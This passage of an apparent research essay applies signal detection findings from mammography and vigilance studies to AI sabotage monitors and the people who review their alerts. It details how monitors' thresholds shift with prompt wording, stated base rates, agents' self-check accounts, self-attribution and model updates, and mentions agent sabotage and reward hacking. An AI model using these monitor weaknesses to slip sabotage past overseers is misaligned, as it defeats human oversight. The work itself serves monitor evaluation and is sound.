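Two features of the Swedish study favoured the original readers. They knew about earlier biopsies and any reported symptoms, while the new readers saw only the current images. The original readers' decisions also helped to determine the labels, because a woman counted as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years. If they called her back, further tests could find a small cancer that might otherwise have remained undiagnosed for two years, in which case she would have counted as healthy. Evans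 and colleagues avoided this second problem because neither of the readings they compared affected the labels.

Access to earlier mammograms may explain much of the laboratory effect. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) studied ten radiologists and 200 mammograms and found reasonable agreement between test-set and clinical readings for the group as a whole, provided the radiologists could see the earlier images. Test participants who review AI transcripts may lack context in the same way, because they see only one record, while a reviewer at work may know the project and what the agent did last week.

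Miglioretti and colleagues found little correlation between how radiologists ranked on test sets and how they ranked in the clinic. The test sets could have ranked them correctly even while misjudging everyone's level of performance. Each of the 83 US radiologists read a test set of about 110 mammograms, and the study compared their results with their clinical records, which covered thousands of mammograms per person on average. Across all the test sets, the rank correlation was 0.15 for hit rates and 0.14 for correct rejections, and neither was reliably different from zero.

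The correlation depended on the test set's composition. Sets with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, gave a correlation of 0.46 for hit rates, while sets with 30 cancers gave correlations close to zero. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects clinical performance better if targets are rarer and harder to find. It makes sense that obvious cancers don't separate good radiologists from weaker ones. It is less clear why fewer cancers should help, since doubling the number ought to make each radiologist's measured hit rate more precise.

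These correlations are also rough. Only 26 radiologists with usable clinical hit rates took the sets with 30 cancers. The clinical hit rates came from an average of 26 cancers per radiologist, so their standard error was about 7 percentage points. That much noise would make any true correlation look weaker.

The same study gives some evidence against a large prevalence effect. Miglioretti and colleagues looked up the original clinical readings of the test mammograms, most of them by other radiologists. The hit rate was 73% to 83% in the clinic and 72% to 83% on the test sets, with no significant difference in any set. However, the test images were digitised films shown on ordinary computer screens, so poorer image quality may have offset an increase in the hit rate due to cancers being more frequent in the test sets.

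### Catch trials or a second reader

If radiologists miss cancers because they seldom see one, a clinic could show them cancers more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, by Weijia Chen and Piers Howe, tested this idea against the practice in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe replaced the second reading with catch trials, which kept the workload the same. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and observers got feedback only on those trials. Chen and Howe told the observers about the catch trials in advance, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

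They expected d′ to rise, partly because Evans's figures suggest that it falls when cancers are rare. In the first experiment, observers looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. The observers took 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target when there were catch trials, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. The hit rate probably rose (odds of about 9 to 1), but so did the false-alarm rate (6 to 1). The odds that d′ had improved were only about 3 to 1.

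The second experiment used blurred discs as tumours and sharp-edged discs as harmless lumps. The hit rate again probably rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. This time observers took no longer to decide that there was no target, and they reported targets in about 10 seconds instead of 18. The catch trials made them quicker to say yes but no better at telling a tumour from the background. A looser criterion adds few false alarms when targets are easy to distinguish once seen, because few harmless images come close to the threshold. Many tumours are hard to distinguish even once seen, so for them a looser criterion adds false alarms along with the extra hits.

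Catch trials gave about the same d′ as a second reader for the same amount of work. The experiment had no condition in which one reader worked without catch trials, so it doesn't show that catch trials are useless. Part of the rise in false alarms may have come from the review process, since in the catch-trial condition a second reviewer rechecked any alarm that the first had rejected. The 14 observers who searched the images in each experiment were mostly undergraduates.

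Professionals may benefit more. Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of cytologists (who examine cells for signs of cancer) and one of baggage screeners, in which a burst of frequent targets both raised d′ and loosened the criterion. But the effect wears off within a few dozen cases, so Chen and Howe spread their catch trials over the whole session.

### How reader studies cope with enrichment

Researchers who run reader studies accept enrichment and try to limit its effects. One method is to collect ratings along with decisions. Gallas and colleagues first asked, "Would you recall this patient?" The radiologist then gave a score on a 101-point scale. Each answer had its own scale, and the two combined into a single scale of 202 points. The scores give a full ROC curve, and the yes-or-no answer marks the radiologist's threshold on it. Researchers can see whether a change in the hit rate comes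 from a different threshold or a different curve.

Another is the multi-reader, multi-case design, in which many radiologists read many of the same cases. Radiologists differ greatly. In Gallas and colleagues' studies, individual hit rates ranged from 40% to 100%, and false-alarm rates from about 20% to more than 90%, so a study with two or three readers could have reported almost anything. The analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. In simplified form, with R readers who all read the same N cases,

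variance of the average result ≈ (variance between readers ÷ R) + (variance between cases ÷ N) + (remaining noise ÷ RN)

Adding readers shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. Suppose hit rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across readers, and the chance of detection has a standard deviation of 30 points across cancers because some are much easier to detect than others. If we ignore the last term, five readers and 50 cancers give a standard error of about 6.2 points. Twenty readers reduce it to 4.8, but with only 50 cancers it can't fall below 4.2, however many readers are added.

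Having every reader read every case is expensive, so Gallas and colleagues split each study's readers and cases into four groups. Each reader read all the cases in their group, both on film and in digital form. This let them run five studies for the cost of two conventional ones. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader.

Regulators accept enriched sets under certain conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives nonbinding recommendations for software that helps radiologists detect abnormalities, and an appendix covers potential sources of bias in retrospective reader studies. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society, enriched sets are useful for stress testing, but developers must design them carefully to avoid bias and to reflect the device's intended patients. The society also says that the FDA encourages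 developers to specify their hypotheses, statistical methods and endpoints in advance.

These rules work best for comparisons, such as radiologists with and without a device, because enrichment affects both conditions. Even then, laboratory results can differ from clinical ones. In the large trial, digital mammography clearly outperformed film for women with dense breasts (AUC 0.78 against 0.68), but in all five of Gallas and colleagues' reader studies, film did slightly better. They attribute the discrepancy to image processing and differences in the statistical analysis. The base rate is probably not responsible, since the comparison gave similar results at every base rate they tried.

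Researchers can also re-weight results to the real base rate. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* excluded test sets with more than 10% cancers unless the results were re-weighted. Re-weighting corrects precision for software with a fixed threshold, but it can't correct for people who behave differently when cancers are common. With 3.5 cancers per 1,000 women, Evans's re-weighted laboratory results predict 3.1 cancers found and 269 false alarms, while the rates from the clinic give 2.5 cancers found and 199 false alarms.

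Monitor evaluations could adopt several of these practices, especially where people review transcripts. Reviewers could first say whether they would escalate a transcript and then give it a score. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors stated only a probability of sabotage. Those probabilities give an ROC curve but don't show which records the auditors would have reported at work. The rule of 20 positive and 20 negative cases would be harder to follow, because 40 audits at 90 minutes each would take 60 hours per person, and these auditors completed about four each. Splitting auditors and records into groups would at least ensure that several people judged each record.

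Miglioretti and colleagues used another method that would suit monitoring. A panel of three experts decided which healthy women had a finding suspicious enough to justify further tests, so that the study could score radiologists separately on whether they called those women back. An honest transcript can also contain something a careful reviewer should question, such as an unexplained deletion of files. Counting every alarm on such a transcript as an error would penalise good judgement.

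Evans's design would most directly measure how rarity affects reviewers. A developer could insert known attacks and matched honest transcripts into the reviewers' ordinary queue over several months, and later give the same reviewers the same transcripts in an enriched set. Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted cases routinely to audit radiologists, though they found the work laborious because they had to invent a patient history for every case and keep each one out of the official records. Inserted transcripts would need similar safeguards so that nobody shut down a system or accused a colleague because of a staged attack.

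## Do language models used as monitors shift their criterion?

Radiologists and luggage screeners learn that targets are rare from the cases they have already seen. A language model used as a monitor usually can't do this, because developers typically call it afresh for each transcript, with the same weights and instructions and no memory of earlier ones. Used this way, it should treat the ten-thousandth honest transcript the same as the first, apart from random variation in its answers.

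The monitor's criterion can still move for other reasons. The prompt may state how common attacks are. The way a piece of work is presented may make it look more or less suspicious. Developers may switch to a new version of the model or rewrite its instructions. The model can also learn that attacks are rare if it judges many transcripts in one conversation, consults a memory of past decisions, or gets further training on live cases.

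Experiments have varied stated base rates, presentation, and model versions and prompts. No published experiment seems to have given monitors long runs of transcripts with different shares of attacks and measured both hits and false alarms, so it is untested whether monitors learn from earlier cases how rare attacks are. Most existing experiments also use tasks far from sabotage, such as checking restaurant recommendations.

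### A base rate in the prompt

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock asked six open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and stated in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons.

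Incidental wording also affected the criterion. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved it by 0.78 on average, about two thirds of the average shift of 1.19 from quadrupling the stated share.

An ideal observer would respond to the stated share by a fixed amount. Laubrock measured each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gave to "AI" over "human". Going from 20% to 80% should add the same amount to the log-odds of every text:

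ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Before post-training, the six models shifted their criterion by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the ideal shift. After post-training, five of them shifted it by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by about 1.2 both before and after.

The post-trained models overreacted partly because their log-odds were more extreme in general. The overreaction also depended on the wording, as the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

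For a monitor, errors of this size could be serious. Suppose the prompt for the running example's monitor (d′ = 3) says that one transcript in 1,000 is an attack, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The ideal threshold is then 3.80. If the monitor gives the stated rate a weight w instead of 1, its threshold is

d′/2 + w × ln(999) ÷ d′

| Weight on the stated base rate | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
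|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0.06 | 1.64 | 91% | 5.1% |
| 0.51 | 2.67 | 63% | 0.37% |
| 1 (ideal) | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 1.3 | 4.49 | 7% | 0.0004% |
| 3.9 | 10.48 | 0% | 0% |

The weights in the table are the extremes that Laubrock found for base and post-trained models. The calculation assumes that these weights hold at a stated rate of 0.1%, which nobody has tested. If they do, the same sentence could leave one monitor almost unchanged and effectively switch another off.

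If a shift is the same for every transcript, developers can correct it by resetting the threshold on the monitor's scores, because the ranking of the transcripts doesn't change. In Laubrock's base models, the shift was nearly uniform across texts. In the post-trained models, which are the kind developers would use as monitors, it varied much more, with a standard deviation across texts of up to 3.14. A shift that uneven can change the ranking, which a new threshold can't fix. It seems safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt and account for it when setting the threshold.

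The models were also bad at telling AI texts from human texts. After post-training, their d′ ranged from −1.01 to +0.68 on the standard prompt, where a negative value means they tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A model that can barely tell the two apart may rely on a stated number more than a competent monitor would.

### How the work is presented

Agents often report that they have checked their own work, which might make a monitor too trusting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this on five language models that had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks gave several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and a set of customer reviews. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke one. When it broke one, the model could always see a review that revealed the problem.

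The assistant either gave no explanation of how it had reached its recommendation or gave one of three: a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough in which it also claimed to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgments.

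The models became more likely to reject recommendations, rather than too trusting. When the reviews had no labels, the rate of false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. The hit rate rose only from about 99% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The criterion c shifted toward rejection, from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68.

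The effect differed greatly between models. The table gives false-alarm rates for the three that reacted most.

| Model | No labels, no account | No labels, most elaborate account | Labels, no account | Labels, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the false-alarm rates of two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically reliable. Both models came from the same developer, so the study can't show what made them more stable.

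Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the model could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated that explanation, and about half of the remaining false alarms came from models treating a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a criterion shift, but the near-perfect hit rate makes this hard to establish. The pooled d′ stayed high only because misses fell from about four in 285 to none. A single miss with the most elaborate account would have reduced that d′ from about 2.7 to 2.3.

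For Qwen3-next-80B, the published criterion values and false-alarm rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. Because the hit rate is at its ceiling, the figures would be the same whether the model needed less evidence to reject work or correct work looked worse to it. The second explanation fits the complaints about unlabelled reviews at least as well, because a longer account contains more claims that the model can't confirm.

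Either way, the users get more false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are wrong, moving from no account to a detailed one would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% were wrong, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

The experiment suggests that a monitor could raise more alarms simply because an agent has started to describe its checks at greater length. It remains unclear whether a saboteur could use an elaborate account to hide an error that is hard to see.

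Prompt layout can push verdicts the other way. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 frontier models on tasks closer to monitoring, including judging the actions of computer-using agents and approving code changes. Models often rated the same action more favourably when its position in the conversation implied they had taken it themselves. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. A test using a fixed set of other models' transcripts would therefore underestimate the bias. If ratings rise equally for good and bad actions, the bias is a criterion shift, but if they rise more for bad actions, discriminability falls too.

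Earlier verdicts on the same case can also influence a monitor. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked a database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. The judge that had also received a false warning from a pre-screening step still marked the run as a failure. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes less obvious ways for a score to reach a later judge, such as a tag on a revised answer or a label from an earlier stage of processing. When a second monitor reviews the first one's alarms, telling it about the alarm makes the two monitors' errors less independent.

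### A new version or a new prompt

Dong and colleagues compared the criteria of 44 open models with a test called FLIPACT. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, so the evidence scale is the same for all the models. The criterion is the score at which a model becomes more likely to answer yes than no. A positive value means the model answers yes less often than it should.

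Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, scored +2.18 and −1.10. Dong and colleagues advise reading only the sign and rank of these values, because some models always say yes to fewer than half of the questions, even when the tool would help. The signs alone still indicate that one release says yes too rarely and the other too often. An update to a monitor could therefore change how often it raises alarms, even if its developer did not intend this.

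Some of the reluctance came from a bias toward the word "no", regardless of the evidence. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake, they found that this bias was the main reason four of 16 models were conservative. A monitor with the same bias would flag too few transcripts if asked whether each one contains sabotage, and too many if asked whether each one is honest.

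A model's criterion on FLIPACT was also a poor predictor of its criterion on other benchmarks. The correlation was close to zero on three of four other benchmarks, and on the fourth it depended on three models. A developer therefore can't find out how cautious a monitor is about sabotage by testing it on a different task.

Further training can move the criterion without changing how well a model discriminates. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of four models so that they answered yes more readily, then trained the original models to imitate the adjusted copies. Qwen3-8B's criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in discriminability.

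The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where the trained models became more ready to act in all 23 combinations that the researchers scored. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value on the five benchmarks where the researchers could compute it, so a developer who compared two versions of a monitor by AUC alone would miss such a change.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to real monitoring. It tested 22 models on 3,010 responses, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, or exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and a second also asked the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour. Some models also received a third prompt with a few labelled examples.

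The table shows the overall results for four monitors. The values of d′ and c come from the equal-width formulas.

| Monitor | Prompt | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Verdict only | 36% | 32% | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Quote evidence | 25% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Examples | 18% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Verdict only | 17% | 41% | 1.18 | −0.36 |
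| DeepSeek-V3 | Quote evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.05 | −0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples | 22% | 35% | 1.16 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict only | 15% | 36% | 1.39 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quote evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.27 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Examples | 11% | 46% | 1.33 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 30% | 39% | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quote evidence | 20% | 36% | 1.20 | −0.24 |
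| Qwen3-14B | Examples | 30% | 29% | 1.08 | +0.01 |

For three of the four monitors, asking for evidence mostly shifted the criterion. These monitors had fewer misses but more false alarms, and d′ fell slightly. Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds. The labelled examples made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to raise an alarm but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini more likely to, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

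The rise in false alarms is surprising, because the evidence prompt also told monitors to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to provide evidence encourages monitors to read too much into a response. The prompt may also have broadened what monitors counted as misbehaviour, since it asked for any "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety and allowed monitors to report minor problems. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

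Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour had larger effects. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to detect insecure code, its miss rate on code that exploited flaws in the scoring rose from 43% to 90%, while its false alarm rate fell from 47% to 1%. They conclude that the training generalises badly.

After training, the monitor had almost stopped raising alarms on this kind of case, but it did not clearly discriminate worse. The usual formula gives a d′ of about 0.25 before training and 1.05 after, though part of the increase could be an artefact of assuming that the signal and noise distributions are equally wide. With a zROC slope of 0.6, d_a is about 0.3 before and 0.15 after. The monitor discriminated poorly both times, and most of the extra misses came from a stricter criterion.

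Training the same model on cases where an AI agreed with a user's wrong answer had the opposite effect. On the code that exploited scoring flaws, misses fell to 15% and false alarms rose to 79%, while d′ stayed at about 0.2. The miss rate alone would make this training look highly successful.

A developer could instead try to adjust the criterion through the model's temperature, but Cacioli's experiments found that this changes discriminability as well.

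### Learning from earlier cases

The closest thing to a test of learned rarity is an experiment in which models judge many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models items from code review, content moderation and nutrition, either in a fresh conversation or after earlier turns whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Across 84,088 calls, the earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average.

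For an item that a model would reject half the time, a change of five percentage points corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.95 in the best-known luggage-search experiment with people. If the running example's threshold became stricter by 0.13, its hit rate would fall from 75% to about 71%. The shift could be larger for difficult cases, because the average includes items on which the model's answer was nearly certain and could change little.

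The pattern also differs from the human prevalence effect, in which people's criterion shifts more when the difference in base rates is larger. For the models, five earlier turns had as much influence as 50, and the position of the five biased turns within a 50-turn conversation did not matter. The models seem to have reacted to the presence of one-sided answers rather than gradually estimating how common each answer was. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item, which removes the problem but requires sending the instructions again each time.

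The content of earlier cases can affect a model's judgments differently from the answers given to those cases. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), language models scored several documents at a time for relevance to a search query. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave the same documents lower scores after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. The larger Llama 2 model did the same in short batches, but showed a weak opposite effect in the longest batches.

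If monitors react in the same way, a slightly odd transcript would look more suspicious after a series of plainly honest ones. A monitor's threshold for raising an alarm would then fall when attacks are rare, whereas people's usually rises.

A prompt that reduces this contrast effect in one model may not reduce it in another. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, told models to adopt different personalities. An agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight set-ups for both Llama 3 models but in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check whether the judgments became more accurate.

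Both influences can affect a monitor that has a memory. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases separately and found that they pushed new decisions in opposite directions. The facts produced a contrast, as in the relevance experiment. If a monitor's memory holds thousands of cleared transcripts, the recorded verdicts might therefore make it more lenient, while the ordinary work in those transcripts might make new work look more suspicious by comparison. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger in a sabotage monitor.

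Retraining has a more predictable effect, at least for a classifier that estimates the probability of an attack. The base rate in the training data adds a constant to such a classifier's log-odds. If developers train it on equal numbers of attacks and benign transcripts, then retrain it on live traffic in which one transcript in 1,000 is an attack, all its log-odds should fall by about ln(999), or 6.9. In theory the ranking of transcripts stays the same, so developers can correct for the shift by changing the threshold.

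Errors in the training labels are harder to correct. People who label live cases may miss attacks because attacks are rare, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that this prevalence effect can persist when many people's labels are combined.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) starts from research on how people watch for rare signals. It measured the length of models' explanations and their stated confidence, so it can't show whether the models detected fewer rare failures.

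### Verdicts that hardly move

Other evidence suggests that AI judges are too rigid rather than too easily swayed. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to label users' requests as safe or unsafe under different policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral questions about sensitive topics were unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the new policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

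The judges seem to have understood the policies, because they changed their answers more than twice as often when Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety. The researchers conclude that safety training gives models their own boundary, which the models keep applying when told to use another. Judges also kept most of their verdicts when given background information about a request, but they used that information better when the request contained slang or events from after their training.

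This is only partial evidence against criterion shifts, because a new policy changes which cases count as targets and a criterion shift does not. Counting changed verdicts can also miss changes in a judge's log-odds, which may shift considerably without crossing the point at which the verdict changes. This probably happened in Laubrock's 24 comparisons with no criterion shift.

These results are consistent with context having the most influence when a model has little evidence to judge by. Laubrock's models could barely tell the texts apart, Temkit's effect was largest for items on which models were uncertain, and the safety judges used new information mainly when a request was unfamiliar. If this also holds for sabotage, changes in the prompt or in earlier cases would affect a monitor's verdicts on well-hidden attacks the most and on blatant attacks very little. A test made up of blatant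 attacks would then make the monitor's criterion look more stable than it is.

The sizes of these shifts shouldn't be carried over to sabotage monitors, because they varied several-fold between models even on a single task, and many of the models were small or have since been replaced by stronger ones. But a sabotage monitor's hit and false-alarm rates are likewise specific to a particular combination of model version, prompt and context. Developers can check the effect of a change much more easily than a hospital can, because they can run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts without memory of the first run affecting the second.

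## How well do people keep watch and review alerts that are rarely real?

When a monitor raises an alarm, a person usually has to decide whether it is real. If nearly all alarms are false, the job resembles that of a radar operator watching an almost empty screen, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported tests in which people watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and had to report an occasional double step. They caught fewer as the watch went on, and the decline was clear after half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect.

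### Expectations from practice

Part of the decline depends on how often signals appeared in practice before the watch. In the 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley found that people who had practised with frequent signals showed a steeper decline once signals became rare than people who had practised with rare ones. The first group had learned to expect many signals, and they became more reluctant to report one as they learned that signals were now rare.

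A later experiment by the same pair supports this explanation. Every two seconds, observers saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose with the share of targets, and both tended to fall during the watch. The criterion became stricter over time, especially when targets were rare, while d′ did not change.

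Craig suggested in 1978 that observers adjust until they report about as many signals as there are. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported the idea that people start by overestimating how common signals are, report too many, and then cut back.

Such an adjustment could have a large effect. Suppose a reviewer with the running example's d′ of 3 practises on transcripts of which half are attacks, then moves to a queue where 2% are. With the threshold still at the midpoint between the two curves, the reviewer catches 93% of attacks and flags 6.7% of honest transcripts, or about four alarms for every attack in the queue. If the reviewer then tightens the threshold until alarms are as numerous as attacks, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 0.6%. A manager might blame the drop in hits on fatigue and schedule more breaks, even though the reviewer's ability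 to tell attacks from honest work has not changed.

This is the closest human parallel to calibrating a monitor on an enriched test set and then deploying it. But a person's performance drifts away from the tested level, while software with a fixed threshold would stay at 93% and keep raising four alarms per attack. The vigilance experiments mostly lasted minutes or hours, so they don't show how long the drift would take in someone who reviews transcripts for months.

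### What gets worse during a watch

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether a criterion shift explains the whole decline in hits. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers' criterion became stricter and d′ stayed the same, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when people watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. John Swets reviewed the evidence in the 1970s and sided mostly with Broadbent and Gregory. He found that a stricter criterion often accounted for the entire loss of hits, and that when d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

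Raja Parasuraman then argued that d′ falls only when events arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for slightly louder tones among identical ones, or for a tone inside a burst of noise, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four versions over 45 minutes, but d′ fell only in the fast version with the louder tones.

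A much larger synthesis seemed to overturn this. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that discriminability fell in the vast majority of them, including many slow tasks and tasks that required no comparison from memory. The average effect size was 0.71. They divided each change by a measure of error for the change over time rather than by the spread between people, so this figure isn't directly comparable with effect sizes in the research on rare targets.

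Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these declines might not be real. Observers in vigilance tasks make very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that if there are no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits, which looks like a loss of discriminability.

Suppose an observer sees 20 signals and 200 non-signals in each half of a watch, raises no false alarms in either half, and catches 18 signals in the first half and 15 in the second. With the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%, d′ appears to drop from about 4.0 to 3.5. But an observer whose d′ stayed at 4 while the threshold rose from 2.7 to 3.3 would catch about the same shares of signals and would have a roughly even chance of raising no false alarms in either half. A monitor's reviewers could show the same false drop in d′ if they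 rarely escalate honest transcripts. A′, a common alternative to d′, doesn't solve the problem, because in simulations it falls whenever the threshold moves away from neutral.

To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some named animals without four legs, and these drew more false alarms. When the researchers counted every non-target, d′ appeared to fall in both groups. It no longer fell when they counted only the animal non-targets, but the criterion still shifted.

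This shows that a criterion shift can be mistaken for lost discriminability, but one experiment with a word task can't show that this happened in the 138 conditions. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, reply that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in criterion or discriminability, and that Thomson and colleagues neglected earlier work, including research on expectancy. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and consider it unwarranted to reject a loss of discriminability for every vigilance task.

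One remedy is to design tasks that produce more false alarms, though these tasks may no longer measure the same thing. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest one in which people watch a stream of images and respond to those that stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection declines within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat the watch many times in one session, and they could use instructions or rewards to make people readier to respond. Harry Jerison had objected to this kind of solution decades earlier, on the grounds that long stretches in which nothing happens and nobody responds make vigilance difficult, and encouraging false alarms may change that.

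Lapses of attention are another possible cause. An inattentive observer reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. If someone who performed like the monitor in the running example stopped paying attention a fifth of the time, the hit rate would fall from 75% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.8%. The standard formulas would then give a d′ of 2.7 instead of 3 and a criterion of 1.08 instead of 0.83, even though neither had changed while the observer was paying attention.

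McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three causes by varying the strength of the signal. When the criterion becomes stricter, people need a stronger signal before they respond. When discriminability falls, their responses depend less sharply on signal strength. When they lapse, they miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani compared early with late performance and found evidence of all three. But when other researchers applied the method to a larger data set, lapses better explained the apparent loss of discriminability.

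A stricter criterion makes reviewers miss mostly borderline attacks, whereas lapses in attention make them miss blatant and subtle attacks alike. If reviewers have started to miss attacks that anyone would recognise, they have probably stopped reading carefully, and their manager won't fix that by urging them to be more suspicious.

Reviewing transcripts also differs from watching a dial, because a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals persist. Mammograms also stay in view, and *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of more than a million screened women in which radiologists' cancer detection did not fall with time on task. A decline during a shift is therefore probably a smaller problem for reviewers than the expectation, formed over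 many shifts, that the next alert will be false.

### Reviewers see a different base rate

The base rate for people who review a monitor's alerts is the monitor's precision. In the running example, with 100 attacks in a million transcripts, that is 75 real attacks among 10,074 alerts, or about 0.7%. If they confirm 70% of the real attacks they see, the whole pipeline catches

75% × 70% ≈ 53%

of attacks. A developer who reported only the monitor's hit rate would overstate what the system catches by 22 percentage points.

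The 70% figure matches the hit rate of Evans's radiologists in the clinic. In the laboratory, those radiologists caught 88%. If reviewers did as well on an enriched set of alerts, the test would predict that the pipeline catches 66% of attacks. At the radiologists' clinical rates of 70% for hits and 20% for false alarms, reviewers would escalate 53 attacks and about 2,000 honest transcripts.

Transcripts that reach reviewers are also harder to judge than a random sample, because the monitor has already removed the honest work that looks ordinary. On the running example's evidence scale, the average attack scores 3 standard deviations above the average honest transcript. Among flagged transcripts, the average attack scores 3.4 above that same baseline and the average honest transcript 2.7, so the gap shrinks to 0.7. A reviewer who relied on the same clues as the monitor would struggle to tell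 them apart. Reviewers add most when they have information the monitor lacks, such as whether somebody asked the agent to delete the files it deleted.

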